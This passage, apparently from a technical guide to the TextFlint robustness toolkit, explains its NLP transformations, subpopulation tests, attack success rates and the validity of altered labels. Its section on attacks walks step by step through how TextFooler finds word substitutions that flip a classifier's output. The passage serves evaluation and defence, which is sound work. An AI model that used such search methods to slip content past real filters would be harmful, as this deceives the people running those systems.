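SwapAnt considers only nouns and the adjectives that WordNet calls satellites, which are less basic adjectives grouped around a central one. It skips "hot" in the sense of temperature because that is a central adjective. It also replaces the first occurrence of a word's letters, even inside another word, so replacing "man" with "woman" in "a woman and a man" could produce "a wowoman and a man".

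NumWord, which comes from the same stress tests, changes a number in the premise to create a contradictory sentence. In the documentation's example, "Mr Zhang has 10 students" conflicts with "Mr Zhang has more than 20 students". TextFlint's source code uses the first number it finds, but it skips numbers from 1000 to 2020, presumably because they may be years, and doesn't recognise numbers written as words.

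NumWord ignores the original label and discards the hypothesis. It pairs the original premise with an altered copy and labels the pair "contradiction". The altered copy becomes the premise and the original premise becomes the hypothesis, which does little harm because contradiction is symmetric. The file still contains a line for creating an entailed version of the sentence, but the developers disabled it.

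SwapAnt and NumWord produce only contradictions, so a model that answered "contradiction" to everything would get 100 per cent on both. SwapAnt's paired originals are all entailments, so the same model would rise from 0 to 100 per cent, and one that always answered "entailment" would fall from 100 to 0. NumWord's originals can have any of the three labels, and their hypotheses differ from the transformed ones. A fall in score from the original file to the transformed one therefore combines the effect of the edit with the effect of a different mix of correct answers. The transformed score is easier to interpret alone, as the share of these contradictions that the model recognised.

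AddSent keeps the original pair and its label. By default, it adds a remark ending "the sun is not moon, the moon is not sun" to the hypothesis. The download page describes the remark as added to the premise, but TextFlint's source code adds it to the hypothesis.

The difference matters to anyone who replaces the default sentence, as the documentation suggests. A premise entails a hypothesis only if everything in the hypothesis follows from it. The default remark about the sun is true whatever the premise is, so an entailment should remain one, and any replacement has to be equally beyond doubt. The documentation's example adds "today is Monday". If a user appended that to a hypothesis, the premise would no longer entail it, because the premise doesn't establish what day it is, but TextFlint would keep the old label.

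Overlap comes from HANS, short for *Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems*, an English dataset that tests whether models judge entailment by shared words. It fills templates to create pairs that share many words, such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors". Since the pairs don't come from the user's examples, there is no original score to compare with, and the result is only the model's accuracy on the new pairs.

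HANS uses two labels, entailment and non-entailment, but NLI models normally choose among three: entailment, neutral and contradiction. The judges who heard about the resignation may or may not have heard the actors themselves, so the best of the three answers is neutral. TextFlint's documentation labels an Overlap example a contradiction, although its premise, "I hope Tom can go to school", doesn't contradict "Tom goes to school". A model that correctly answered "neutral" could be marked wrong. Counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, in the file and in the model's predictions, fixes this.

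### Transformations for the remaining English tasks

The transformations for semantic matching, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, closely resemble those for NLI. SwapWord replaces a word with its antonym, and SwapNum changes a number. In TextFlint's documentation, the resulting pairs have the label 0, for "different". The download page wrongly describes SwapWord as adding a meaningless sentence.

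In TextFlint's source code, the semantic-matching version of Overlap produces both labels, giving a pair 1 if its template is an entailment and 0 if it isn't. Each call ignores the user's example and fills every template at least once, so a handful of input examples should be enough to create a large test set.

| Task | Transformations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | SwapSpecialEnt replaces the name of a film or person. AddSum inserts a Wikipedia summary after such a name. DoubleDenial changes "I love NLP" to "I don't hate NLP". | Stays |
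| Part-of-speech tagging | SwapPrefix changes "pre-fixed" to "trans-fixed". SwapMultiPOS replaces a word with one that can be several parts of speech, as in "There is an imponderable on the desk". | Tags stay, though the meaning doesn't |
| Coreference resolution (finding expressions that refer to the same thing) | Six transformations delete, repeat, insert, replace or shuffle sentences, or append an unrelated paragraph. Most affect 20 per cent of the sentences by default. | Links between surviving expressions stay; RndDelete removes the labels of deleted sentences |
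| Relation extraction (finding, for example, who was born where) | SwapEnt replaces the two names, SwapTriplePos rephrases the sentence, and InsertClause adds a description of a name. | Relation stays |
| Dependency parsing | AddSubtree inserts a clause, as in "He, who was born in China, loves NLP". RemoveSubtree takes one out. | Structure of the other words stays |

DoubleDenial should be used with some caution. "I don't hate NLP" expresses weaker sentiment than "I love NLP", so a reader might label it neutral if the dataset has a neutral class.

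RndShuffle and RndDelete can also remove the information a person needs to resolve a reference. If the sentence that introduces a woman is deleted, a reader can't tell who "she" is. These transformations are better suited to testing systems that must handle damaged documents than systems that process complete articles.

### Five transformations for Chinese

Some Chinese sentences can be divided into words in more than one way, and TextFlint's five Chinese word segmentation (CWS) transformations make the correct division harder to find. The label is the list of correct word boundaries. When a replacement differs in length from the original, the boundaries shift to match.

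SwapName changes a person's name so that its first character could join the character before it. Gui and colleagues start with 我朝小明挥了挥手, "I waved at Xiao Ming". Here 朝 means "towards" and 小明 is the name. The transformation changes the name to 向明, Xiang Ming. The characters 朝向 also form a word, meaning "towards", so a model may divide the sentence wrongly:

- Correct: 我 (I) / 朝 (towards) / 向明 (Xiang Ming)
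- Wrong: 我 (I) / 朝向 (towards) / 明 (Ming)

A person can rule out the wrong division because it leaves 明 as a stray character. SwapName is a clean test because it keeps the correct boundaries in the same places and only adds a tempting wrong division.

SwapNum replaces a number with another of similar size, often one with more characters. For instance, 三十 (thirty) could become 二十七 (twenty-seven). A model has to keep the whole number together instead of splitting it at a familiar point.

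SwapVerb uses reduplication, a common pattern in which Chinese speakers repeat a verb, often to make the action sound brief or casual. The verb 看 (look) can become 看看, 看一看, 看了看 or 看了一看, which all mean roughly "look" or "have a look". The added 一 means "one", and 了 marks a completed action. SwapVerb tests whether the model recognises a familiar verb in its longer form.

SwapContraction, which Gui and colleagues also call SwapAcronym, replaces a shortened form with the full one. Their example turns 中国 (China) into 中华人民共和国 (People's Republic of China). The longer name contains 中华 (China), 人民 (people) and 共和国 (republic), each of which can be a separate word, so a model has to either split the name or keep it whole.

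SwapSyn replaces a word with a synonym, for instance 高兴 (happy) with 快乐 (happy). If the new word was not in the model's training data, the model has to infer the word's boundaries from the surrounding characters.

Chinese corpora differ in what counts as a word. 看一看 or a long official name might be a single word in one corpus and several in another. Users should compare a few SwapVerb and SwapContraction results with their corpus's conventions before attributing a low score to the model. SwapName depends less on those conventions.

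### How multilingual TextFlint is

TextFlint supports English and Chinese very unevenly, although Gui and colleagues call it multilingual. Of the 11 tasks in the catalogue, only Chinese word segmentation has transformations designed for Chinese, and these account for five of the 50 task-specific transformations listed. The developers present detailed results for five tasks, and segmentation is the only Chinese one.

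TextFlint's index of modules lists a text processor for Chinese alongside the one for English. But the transformations' base class uses the English processor, as the documentation of ReverseNeg shows. Many universal transformations also make sense only for English or similar languages. Chinese has no capital letters for WordCase to change and no contractions like "won't", and inserting a random letter into 中国 doesn't imitate a mistake that a Chinese writer would make.

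TextFlint is multilingual in the narrow sense that it handles two languages, but in practice it is an English toolkit with a set of tests for Chinese word segmentation. Somebody testing a Chinese sentiment or question-answering model would therefore have to write new transformations or adapt existing ones. AppendIrr, which adds irrelevant sentences, would be among the easier ones to adapt, given a supply of Chinese sentences.

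### Picking a small set

Running every transformation takes a long time and produces many overlapping results. Three or four are enough for a first evaluation if they test different things. A sensible set includes one that imitates errors in the text the model will receive, one that adds something misleading while keeping the label, and, where the task allows, one that changes the label.

Including both transformations that keep the label and transformations that change it helps detect two opposite faults. A model that barely reacts to its input does well when the label stays the same and badly when it changes, while a model that reacts to every edit can do the reverse.

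| Task | First choices | Reason and precaution |
|---|---|---|
| ABSA | RevTgt, AddDiff, Keyboard | The first changes the label and the second keeps it. Add RevNon if many reviews mention several aspects. |
| NER | OOV, EntTypos, SwapLonger | They cover unfamiliar, misspelled and long names. Leave CrossCategory until somebody has checked its labels. |
| MRC | AddSentDiverse, PerturbAnswer, PerturbQuestion-BackTrans | They cover distraction and rewording on both sides. Use ModifyPos if answers cluster in one part of the training passages. |
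| NLI | SwapAnt, AddSent, Overlap | AddSent keeps all three labels, which balances the contradictions from SwapAnt. Merge the labels for Overlap. |
| CWS | SwapName, SwapContraction, SwapSyn | They cover ambiguous boundaries, long names and unfamiliar words. Check the corpus's conventions. |
| Sentiment analysis | Keyboard, AddSum, BackTrans | They cover typing errors, irrelevant detail and rewording. None changes the label, so the user has to write some reversed examples by hand. |

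The intended use should override these suggestions. A company that extracts names from scanned contracts should put Ocr first, even though it is a universal transformation. If the contracts contain many amounts of money and the next step is NLI, NumWord matters more than SwapAnt.

Using a second transformation from the same family is useful mainly for investigating a failure. If a model does badly under BackTrans, for example, SwapSynWordNet can help show why. A similar drop in performance suggests that unfamiliar words are the cause, while a much smaller drop suggests that the model depends on word order or sentence structure, or that the translation damaged the text.

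## Testing subpopulations and running adversarial attacks

Besides transformations, TextFlint offers subpopulations of the unaltered test set and adversarial attacks on a particular model.

### How TextFlint cuts a test set

Gui and colleagues describe four general subpopulations, which work for most tasks. These subpopulations select examples by length, language-model perplexity, the presence of certain phrases, and mentions of men or women.

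Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gave to each word $w_i$ after seeing the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gui and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text.

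To select examples by length or perplexity, TextFlint's source code sorts them from the lowest value to the highest, then cuts the list at percentages of its size. For the 1,120 restaurant reviews, the first fifth is the 224 examples with the lowest values and the last fifth is the 224 with the highest. Gui and colleagues confusingly call the first fifth the "top 20%", so the top 20 per cent by length are the shortest texts.

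The length of an example is the total number of words in the fields the user selects. In natural language inference (NLI), a "long" pair may therefore have a very long premise and a short hypothesis.

By default, TextFlint returns only the shortest fifth. The generator accepts a list of settings for each method, so a user can request both ends at once:

```
"sub_methods": ["LengthSubPopulation"],
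"sub_config": {"LengthSubPopulation": [
    {"intervals": ["0%", "20%"]},
    {"intervals": ["80%", "100%"]}
]}
```

Without percent signs, the code treats whole numbers as positions in the sorted list, so `[80, 100]` selects only 20 examples, the 81st to the 100th. `[0.8, 1]` selects nothing from a test set of normal size, because the code treats 0.8 as a share of the list and 1 as a position.

The phrase and gender subpopulations include every matching example rather than a ranked portion, so their sizes vary. The phrase subpopulation consists of examples that contain keywords associated with negation or questions. In the example from TextFlint's source code, "Who is Jack." matches and "I am Jack." doesn't. Because the test checks words and not grammar, a statement that contains a question word can match too.

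TextFlint selects gender subpopulations using lists of first names and short lists of words such as "he", "husband", "she" and "wife". In its source code, the "man" setting requires a male match and no female match, and "woman" requires the reverse, so a sentence about "his wife" is in neither group. Two other settings select examples that mention both genders or neither. The male word list omits "father" and contains "gentle", perhaps a slip for "gentleman", so "a gentle breeze" counts as a mention of a man.

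TextFlint's README, the introductory page of its code repository, mentions eight subpopulations but doesn't list them. They are most likely two settings for each of the four types: short and long, more and less fluent, negation and question, man and woman. Those are the eight columns in Gui and colleagues' table of results. Counting every setting in the code would give at least ten, because gender has four.

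A subpopulation has no paired file of originals because its examples are unmodified. The user has to compare results on it with results on another subpopulation or the full test set. TextFlint's generator doesn't load the general subpopulations for Chinese word segmentation, so they are unavailable for the only task with transformations designed for Chinese.

### Results on MultiNLI

Gui and colleagues tested eight models on subpopulations of MultiNLI, a large English NLI dataset. They used its "mismatched" part, whose texts come from different kinds of sources than the training examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

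| Attribute | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Negation: 88.33 | Question: 85.36 | 2.97 |
| Length | Shortest fifth: 88.14 | Longest fifth: 85.29 | 2.85 |
| Gender | "Woman": 87.95 | "Man": 85.96 | 1.99 |
| Perplexity | Most fluent fifth: 86.87 | Least fluent fifth: 86.27 | 0.60 |

Two of these averages don't match the scores above them in the published table. The eight printed scores average 85.63 for long texts and 88.20 for "woman". Both mismatches disappear if two digits were swapped in each of XLNet-base's scores, so that the printed 87.45 for long texts should be 84.75 and the printed 88.76 for "woman" should be 86.78. The printed averages are therefore probably right. As printed, XLNet-base is also the only model that does better on long texts than on short ones, and the correction removes this exception.

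All eight models scored higher on negation than on questions, by 2.25 to 3.66 points. The difference between the more and less fluent groups was much less consistent. RoBERTa-base scored the same on both, and XLNet-large scored slightly higher on the less fluent one. Gui and colleagues concluded that fluency had no significant effect.

The gender gap is smaller in the strongest models. It was 3.55 points for BERT-large but only 0.18 for RoBERTa-large (89.43 per cent for "man" and 89.61 for "woman") and 0.49 for ALBERT-xxlarge. If the "man" examples were mislabelled more often, the strongest models should have scored lower on them too. The pattern therefore suggests that something in these examples is harder for weaker models, though it doesn't show that gender is the cause.

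Gui and colleagues didn't report the size of each group, which makes the smaller gaps hard to judge. If a model were about 86 per cent accurate on two groups of 2,000 examples each, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 2.2 points between its scores (a 95 per cent range). With 1,000 examples each, the range widens to about 3 points. Averaging over eight models only partly reduces this variation, because all eight answered the same examples, and an unusually hard batch would lower all their scores.

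### Why one group may be harder than another

A gap in accuracy between two subpopulations shows that the examples differ in difficulty, but not why. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of short pairs right and 80 per cent of long ones, whoever they are about. If 70 per cent of the "woman" examples and 50 per cent of the "man" examples are short, the model will score 87 per cent on the first group and 85 per cent on the second. Length alone would then produce a gender gap of 2 points, about the size of the one Gui and colleagues found.

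The high score on negation may reflect a shortcut, although Gui and colleagues take it to show that models handle negation better than questions. Someone who has to write a hypothesis that contradicts a premise can just add "not". If many negated pairs are contradictions for this reason, a model can score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation. Questions may also be hard for people, since a question isn't true or false and it is often unclear what it entails.

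Three checks help to separate these explanations:

1. Count the labels in each group, and calculate what a model would score by always giving the most common one.
2. Compare examples that are alike in other respects, for instance short contradictions with a negation against short contradictions without one. If the gap disappears, the attribute probably wasn't the cause.
3. Change only the attribute in question and leave the rest of the text alone. For gender, this means rewriting the same sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged, along with any names and titles.

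The second check needs a group of examples without negation, which TextFlint doesn't supply. The user can make it by removing the negation examples from the full test set. The "question" group can't be used instead, because an example can belong to both "question" and "negation".

TextFlint only tests groups that a person has already thought of, so it can also miss a model's weakness, such as poor performance on premises about money. In *Discover, Explain, Improve*, Hua, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark for a different approach, in which software searches for the groups of examples where a language model does badly.

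### Replacing names with female names

Gui and colleagues also used the Prejudice transformation to replace people's names with female names in two tasks, NLI and coreference resolution (finding expressions that refer to the same thing). They reported that every system's accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, but did not specify whether they meant percentage points or a relative drop.

They didn't report a matching test with male names, although the transformation has a setting for it. The transformation can also replace place names, but they didn't report results for those.

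Without the male-name test, the result shows only that accuracy fell when female names replaced the originals. Gui and colleagues suggested that female names were missing from the training data and that models failed to recognise them, but unfamiliar male names might have lowered accuracy just as much. The replacement itself could also have caused the fall. If "John told Mary that he was leaving" becomes "Alice told Mary that he was leaving", "he" no longer fits either person, but the label still links it to the first name. A model's error on such a sentence is not evidence of bias against women.

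According to TextFlint's documentation, Prejudice has two options, `change_type` for names or places and `prejudice_tendency` for the direction of the change. The default type is places, so testing gender requires setting it to `Name`. The control takes little extra work because, as with subpopulations, a list of two settings produces both versions in one run. If female names lower accuracy by 10 points and male names by 9, most of the drop comes from replacing names, whatever their gender. If male names lower it by only 2, gender becomes a more plausible explanation, provided that the two sets of names are equally common and the pronouns still agree.

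Models did better on texts that mention women but worse after female names were inserted. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. The "woman" subpopulation consists of unaltered texts, in which pronouns and names fit together, and many of these texts may contain "she" or "her" but no name. The replacement test puts new names into texts written about other people. A model could produce both results if it handles texts about women well but does worse with unfamiliar names or mismatched pronouns. Neither result establishes a gender bias in either direction.

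### How an attack finds a failure

Each of the 16 attack recipes that TextFlint takes from TextAttack is a ready-made combination of TextAttack's four parts:

- The goal defines success, for instance making a classifier give any wrong label.
- The constraints rule out unacceptable changes, such as replacing a noun with a verb.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms for a word.
- The search method decides which changes to try and in what order.

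The TextFooler recipe, based on a 2019 attack, shows how the parts work together. It targets the earlier example, "Perfect performance by the actor", which the sentiment classifier at first rated positive.

1. The search method deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence falls. It ranks the words by that fall and starts with the most important, in this case "perfect".
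2. The transformation lists words whose embeddings are close to that of "perfect". It uses embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms together and push opposites apart.
3. The constraints remove candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, as judged by another model.
4. The classifier rates the sentence with each remaining candidate. With "spotless", the rating changes to negative, so the goal is met and the attack stops.

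If no candidate had changed the label, the search would have kept the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most and moved on to the next word. The search doesn't try every combination of words, so an attack can fail even when some combination would change the label.

To run an attack in TextFlint, the user lists the attacks in a Python file and gives the file's path in `attack_methods`. The generator then connects each attack to the user's model. Testing Chinese models will take more than this, because recipes such as TextFooler rely on English embeddings and other English resources. TextAttack's documentation lists a later paper, *Expanding Scope*, on adapting English attacks to Chinese.

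### What a success rate measures

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of examples the model originally got right that it gets wrong after the attack changes them. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 examples right and an attack succeeds on 720 of those 900, the success rate is 80 per cent. The model still gets 180 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy under attack is 18 per cent.

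A transformation changes each example without regard to the model, so the average drop in score measures the effect of typical changes of that kind. An attack tries many changes and keeps one that works, so its success rate measures how often the search finds a damaging change. A model could lose only 4 points when synonyms are chosen at random and still fail 80 per cent of the time when an attack chooses them. The average drop matters more when the users are ordinary customers, and the success rate matters more when they are trying to get spam past a filter.

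An average drop can also hide failures. If random synonyms make the same model fail on 60 examples it used to get right, but get 20 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy falls by only 4 points. The success rate doesn't count the 20 lucky corrections.

An attack's success rate depends on how many replacements it considers and how strict its constraints are. BERT-Attack, another recipe, uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* warns that it is "super slow". In one version of the documentation, TextAttack's default is eight candidates per word, compared with 48 in the original paper. A model may therefore look more robust than it did in the paper only because the attack considered fewer candidates. Looser constraints make a model look less robust, and they also allow more changes that alter the correct label, which shouldn't count as successes.

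### Comparing models under attack

Comparing models on the successful examples from an attack on one of them is biased against the model that was attacked. Suppose an attack on model A produces 600 successful examples. A's accuracy on them is zero, because the attack kept only examples that A got wrong. If model B gets 360 of them right, its accuracy is 60 per cent. An attack on B could produce the opposite result, with B at zero and A ahead.

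The saved examples are still useful for finding out how many of A's weaknesses B shares. To rank the two models, a user should run the same recipe on each, with the same constraints, number of candidates and original examples, and then compare accuracy under attack as well as success rates. Both are needed because the attack has fewer examples to work on when a model got fewer right to begin with.

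Gui and colleagues published no such comparison. Their long report describes the 16 recipes but has no table of attack results. TextFlint's README mentions a chart of how XLNet performed on IMDB film reviews under transformations, subpopulations and attacks, but the README's text gives no success rates. Almost all of the developers' evidence about robustness therefore comes from transformations.

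## Checking that the transformed text is still valid

A wrong answer on a transformed example counts against the model only if the example's label is still correct, a property called label validity. TextFlint's developers evaluate the transformed text with automatic scores from a component called the Validator and with human ratings, but neither measures whether the labels are still correct.

### Five automatic measures

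Gui and colleagues list five measures that the Validator can calculate:

- Perplexity, calculated here with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is usually high for misspelled or clumsy text.
- The share of words replaced depends on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. TextFlint divides the length of that series by the length of the sentence.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. TextFlint divides this by the length of the sentence too.
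- Semantic similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar content should get similar lists.
- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences the new text shares with the original.

A user can discard examples whose scores don't meet a threshold. In TextFlint's source code, the Validator takes the original dataset, the transformed dataset and the names of the text fields to compare. Its scores therefore measure changes in wording, and an example with a high score may still have the wrong label.

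For example, in the review "The waiter was friendly and the food was good", the label for the food is "positive". Adding a negation gives "The waiter was friendly and the food was not good", while a paraphrase gives "The waiter was pleasant and the food tasted great". Three of the measures are easy to calculate by hand, counting in words and using standard BLEU with sequences of up to four words.

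| | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original words kept in order | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Word edits divided by original length | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0 |
| Correct label for the food | Negative | Positive |

The negation scores as closer to the original on all three measures, although it makes the old label wrong. The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the original. Perplexity is unlikely to help, since both new versions are fluent. Sentence encoders also tend to place a sentence near its negation, because the two share a topic and almost all their words. The tutorial for TextFlint's *Validator* compares "There is a book on the desk" with several altered sentences, one of which puts the desk on the book and so has the same words as the original but a different meaning.

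Thresholds can also remove good examples. RevTgt is meant to change both the meaning of a review and its label, so a low similarity score is no reason to discard the result. Typing errors are a more common case. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, give the example of a film review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". A perplexity or similarity filter might reject it as unnatural, but real users write like this and the opinion is still clear.

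Chen and colleagues compared several validity filters with people's judgements. They used each filter to sort altered texts into five levels, from least to most likely to be valid, and then checked how many texts at each level people had accepted. Grammar errors, perplexity and sentence similarity gave inconsistent results. The amount of change worked better, with people accepting texts more often when less had been altered. Chen and colleagues were testing their own proposal against its rivals, so this result calls for some caution. It is still useful to TextFlint users because two of the Validator's measures, edit distance and the share of words replaced, also capture the amount of change. These two measures deserve more weight than the similarity score, which, according to Chen and colleagues, is the one TextFlint uses for filtering.

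### What the human raters scored

The developers also hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each transformation in each task, the developers randomly selected 100 pairs of original and transformed texts. They averaged the scores of three native speakers, who rated the texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality.

In the demonstration paper, Wang and colleagues report that average plausibility fell from 3.847 for the original texts to 3.792 for the transformed ones, and average grammaticality fell from 3.947 to 3.825. The worst result for grammaticality was for Ocr on restaurant reviews, where the score fell from 4.15 to 3.12. This isn't surprising, since Ocr puts the wrong characters into words. The raters still found these reviews almost as sensible as before, with plausibility falling only from 4.12 to 4.03.

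Neither paper reports how closely the three raters agreed. An average score of 3 could come from three 3s or from a 1, a 3 and a 5, and the second case would suggest that the raters understood the question differently.

The papers also don't explain who rated the Chinese text. "Native speakers" could mean Chinese speakers rated the Chinese word segmentation (CWS) examples, but the developers describe only one group of raters and don't name a language. This matters because the demonstration paper gives a Chinese result, SwapSyn on CWS, as its largest fall in plausibility.

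The paper also describes this fall of 0.48 as the largest, but its table shows a larger one. ConcatSent, which joins several named entity recognition (NER) examples into one text, lowered plausibility from 4.14 to 3.54, a fall of 0.60.

The two papers also give different totals for the texts rated, about 50,000 in the long report and 100,000 in the demonstration paper. A rough count supports the smaller figure for single transformations. If all 20 universal transformations worked on all 12 tasks, they would make 240 combinations, and the 60 task-specific transformations would bring the total to 300. At 200 texts each, that is 60,000, but the actual number would be lower because some universal transformations don't apply to every task. The developers don't explain the difference. The larger figure may include chained transformations, because the demonstration paper mentions rating combinations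 of two or more and the long report doesn't, or it may count 50,000 pairs as 100,000 texts.

### Differences too small to interpret

Many of the changes in the ratings are no larger than the differences between batches of unaltered text. The plausibility ratings for sentiment analysis show this well:

| Transformation | Original | Transformed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleDenial | 3.26 | 3.37 | +0.11 |
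| AddSum (person) | 3.39 | 3.32 | −0.07 |
| AddSum (film) | 3.26 | 3.34 | +0.08 |
| SwapSpecialEnt (person) | 3.37 | 3.14 | −0.23 |
| SwapSpecialEnt (film) | 3.17 | 3.28 | +0.11 |

The original texts all come from the same task, but their averages range from 3.17 to 3.39, a spread of 0.22. Part of the spread is chance, and part may come from the selection of examples, since each transformation can use only some of the texts. An average can therefore move by about 0.2 without any transformation. Four of the five changes are well within that range. Three of those four are improvements, including the one for adding a needless film summary, which is unlikely to make a review more sensible. It is safer to treat all four as no measurable change. Only the fall of 0.23 after replacing people's names is about as large as the spread among the originals.

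This standard is a little too strict, because each transformed text can be compared with its own original, which removes some of the variation between batches. To show how much it removes, the developers would need to publish the individual ratings, or at least the spread of the differences within pairs.

The fall for ConcatSent looks less dramatic by the same reasoning. Its score dropped by 0.60, from 4.14 for the originals to 3.54 for the joined texts. But 3.54 is normal for unaltered NER text, since the originals for the other four NER transformations scored between 3.48 and 3.73. Gui and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of logical connection between the joined texts. That probably did lower the ratings, but the unusually high starting score may account for much of the fall.

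Ocr lowered the grammaticality score by 1.03, to 3.12, which is too large a fall for this explanation. Scores for the unaltered restaurant reviews also varied, from 4.15 in the Ocr batch to 3.80 in the SpellingError batch, but even the lowest is far above 3.12.

### Good text with the wrong label

The main weakness of the human evaluation is that neither rating measures whether the label is still correct. Reversing the opinion in a review can leave the text sensible and grammatical, so a rater has no reason to give it a lower score even if the old label is now wrong.

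In the developers' own figures for restaurant reviews, SwapAnt lowered plausibility only from 4.09 to 4.03 and grammaticality from 4.01 to 3.77, although its antonyms can reverse the opinion. Ocr had the worst grammaticality score of all, but a review with scanning errors normally keeps its label. A user who chose transformations by their ratings would keep SwapAnt and drop Ocr, even though SwapAnt is more likely to make the label wrong.

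Gui and colleagues base a confidence score for each evaluation result on the ratings. The score can help a user spot garbled text, but not wrong answers.

Later researchers have recognised the same gap. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests embedding models on transformed text, and its human evaluation resembles TextFlint's. Three annotators judged 100 pairs for each of eight transformations, rating each pair for fluency and for how well the output made the intended change while preserving the meaning. The researchers considered these 4,800 ratings only indirect evidence that the labels had survived, even though one of the two criteria covered meaning. They therefore added an exploratory check on a dataset whose labels are ratings of how similar two sentences are. People rated the similarity of sentence pairs before and after transformation, and the researchers compared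 the ratings. This tests the labels directly, because people do the same task as the model.

### CrossCategory and ambiguous names

A direct test of this kind matters most for CrossCategory, which replaces names but keeps their tags. Models' scores fall by about half on the text it produces, but this drop shows a weakness in the models only if a reader could still work out the tags.

TextFlint picks each replacement from a list that matches the original tag, so it replaces a person's name with something listed as a person. This doesn't guarantee that the new text is valid, because many names belong to several categories, and the file TextFlint loads the lists from gives only one category for each entry.

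Suppose the list of people contains "Washington". The result depends on the sentence:

- "Smith said he would retire" becomes "Washington said he would retire". The word "he" shows that Washington is a person, so the tag is valid and a model that answers "location" has made a mistake.
- "Everyone admired Smith" becomes "Everyone admired Washington". This could be a person, a city or a sports team. The stored tag is one reasonable answer among several, so a different answer from the model isn't evidence of a fault.

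If the list of people contained "Shanghai", the second sentence would become "Everyone admired Shanghai", and most readers would say the stored tag was wrong.

The plausibility of CrossCategory's output fell from 3.48 to 3.44 and its grammaticality from 3.41 to 3.32. The sentences about Washington and Shanghai are all sensible, correct English, so these small drops don't indicate how many tags can be recovered.

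A human baseline would show how much of the models' fall in F1 on CrossCategory is a real weakness and how much comes from the test. People who know the tagging rules would tag a sample of the transformed sentences without seeing the originals or the stored tags, and the researchers would calculate their F1 as they do for a model. The same people should also tag some unaltered sentences, to show how well they apply the rules. If they scored 95 on the originals and 90 on the CrossCategory versions, readers could recover nearly all the tags, and most of the models' fall would be a real weakness. If they scored only 50 on the CrossCategory versions, even an ideal model could do little better, and most of the fall would come from the test. Gui and colleagues didn't publish such a baseline, so the size of the weakness that CrossCategory exposes is unknown.

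### What direct checks of validity have found

Researchers who checked altered examples one by one have often found that many were invalid. Adversarial attacks, which TextFlint also offers, produce the highest rates of invalid examples.

Chen and colleagues hired people to judge whether the examples produced by three attacks were valid. The judges found only 25.5 per cent valid for an attack that takes replacement words from a language model, 20.0 per cent for one that uses synonyms, and 31.5 per cent for one that adds typing errors. In one invalid example, BERT-Attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" in a positive film review. The model correctly classified the new text as negative, but this counted as a successful attack.

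They then measured how validity depends on the amount of change. For each kind of attack and each amount of change, three annotators saw 50 examples that had fooled the model, together with the originals and their labels. An example counted as valid if a majority found that the original label still applied and that the text determining the label had kept its meaning. The table gives the percentage of valid examples.

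| Kind of change | 5% altered | 10% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, any number per word (share of characters) | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 |
| Typing errors, one per word (share of words) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Synonyms (share of words) | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| Words suggested by a language model (share of words) | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 |

These figures are reassuring for TextFlint's Typos transformation, which by default makes single errors in up to 30 per cent of the words. In the closest condition of the experiment, all 50 examples were valid. The figures for synonyms are more worrying, because SwapSyn normally alters about a tenth of the words, and at that level only 32 per cent of the attack's examples were valid. One threshold can't serve every transformation, because altering 30 per cent of the words left the examples valid when the changes were single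 typing errors but made most of them invalid when the changes were synonyms.

The rates for synonyms don't apply directly to SwapSyn, for two reasons. The annotators could reject an example whose meaning had shifted even if its label was still correct, so the standard was stricter than label validity. They also saw only examples that had changed the model's prediction, and wrong labels are much more common among those.

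Wrong labels can make a model appear to fail more often than it does. Suppose a two-way sentiment test has 1,000 transformed examples, 100 of them wrongly labelled, and the model classifies 90 per cent of the texts correctly in both groups. It makes 90 real mistakes on the 900 examples with correct labels. On the other 100, it gives 90 right answers, which the test counts as mistakes. Half of the 180 apparent failures are therefore false alarms, although only a tenth of the labels are wrong.

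Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems*, found an even higher rate of false alarms in NER. They ran two attacks, BERT-Attack and CLARE, on a model trained on CoNLL 2003 and inspected 50 reported failures from each by hand. The model had made a real error in only 12 of the BERT-Attack failures and 14 of the CLARE failures.

Their own testing method did much better on the same dataset, with real errors in 171 of 178 reported failures. It makes a small change that shouldn't affect the names' categories, such as turning a statement into a question or swapping two people's names, and reports any case where the model's tags become inconsistent. This means it doesn't rely on a stored label for the altered text. The researchers judged the results themselves and may have been generous, but the design avoids CrossCategory's difficulty.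 Yu and colleagues noted that the same name can belong to different categories in different contexts, so they discarded altered sentences whose meaning had moved too far from the original.

The problem hasn't gone away with newer ways of generating text. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes a dataset in which the context of an argument changes in a specified direction, for instance from a reliable source to an unreliable one. Two student annotators saw each pair with the differences highlighted and chose whether the property had increased, decreased or stayed the same, or whether the change was irrelevant. Their accuracy was 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.57. It is

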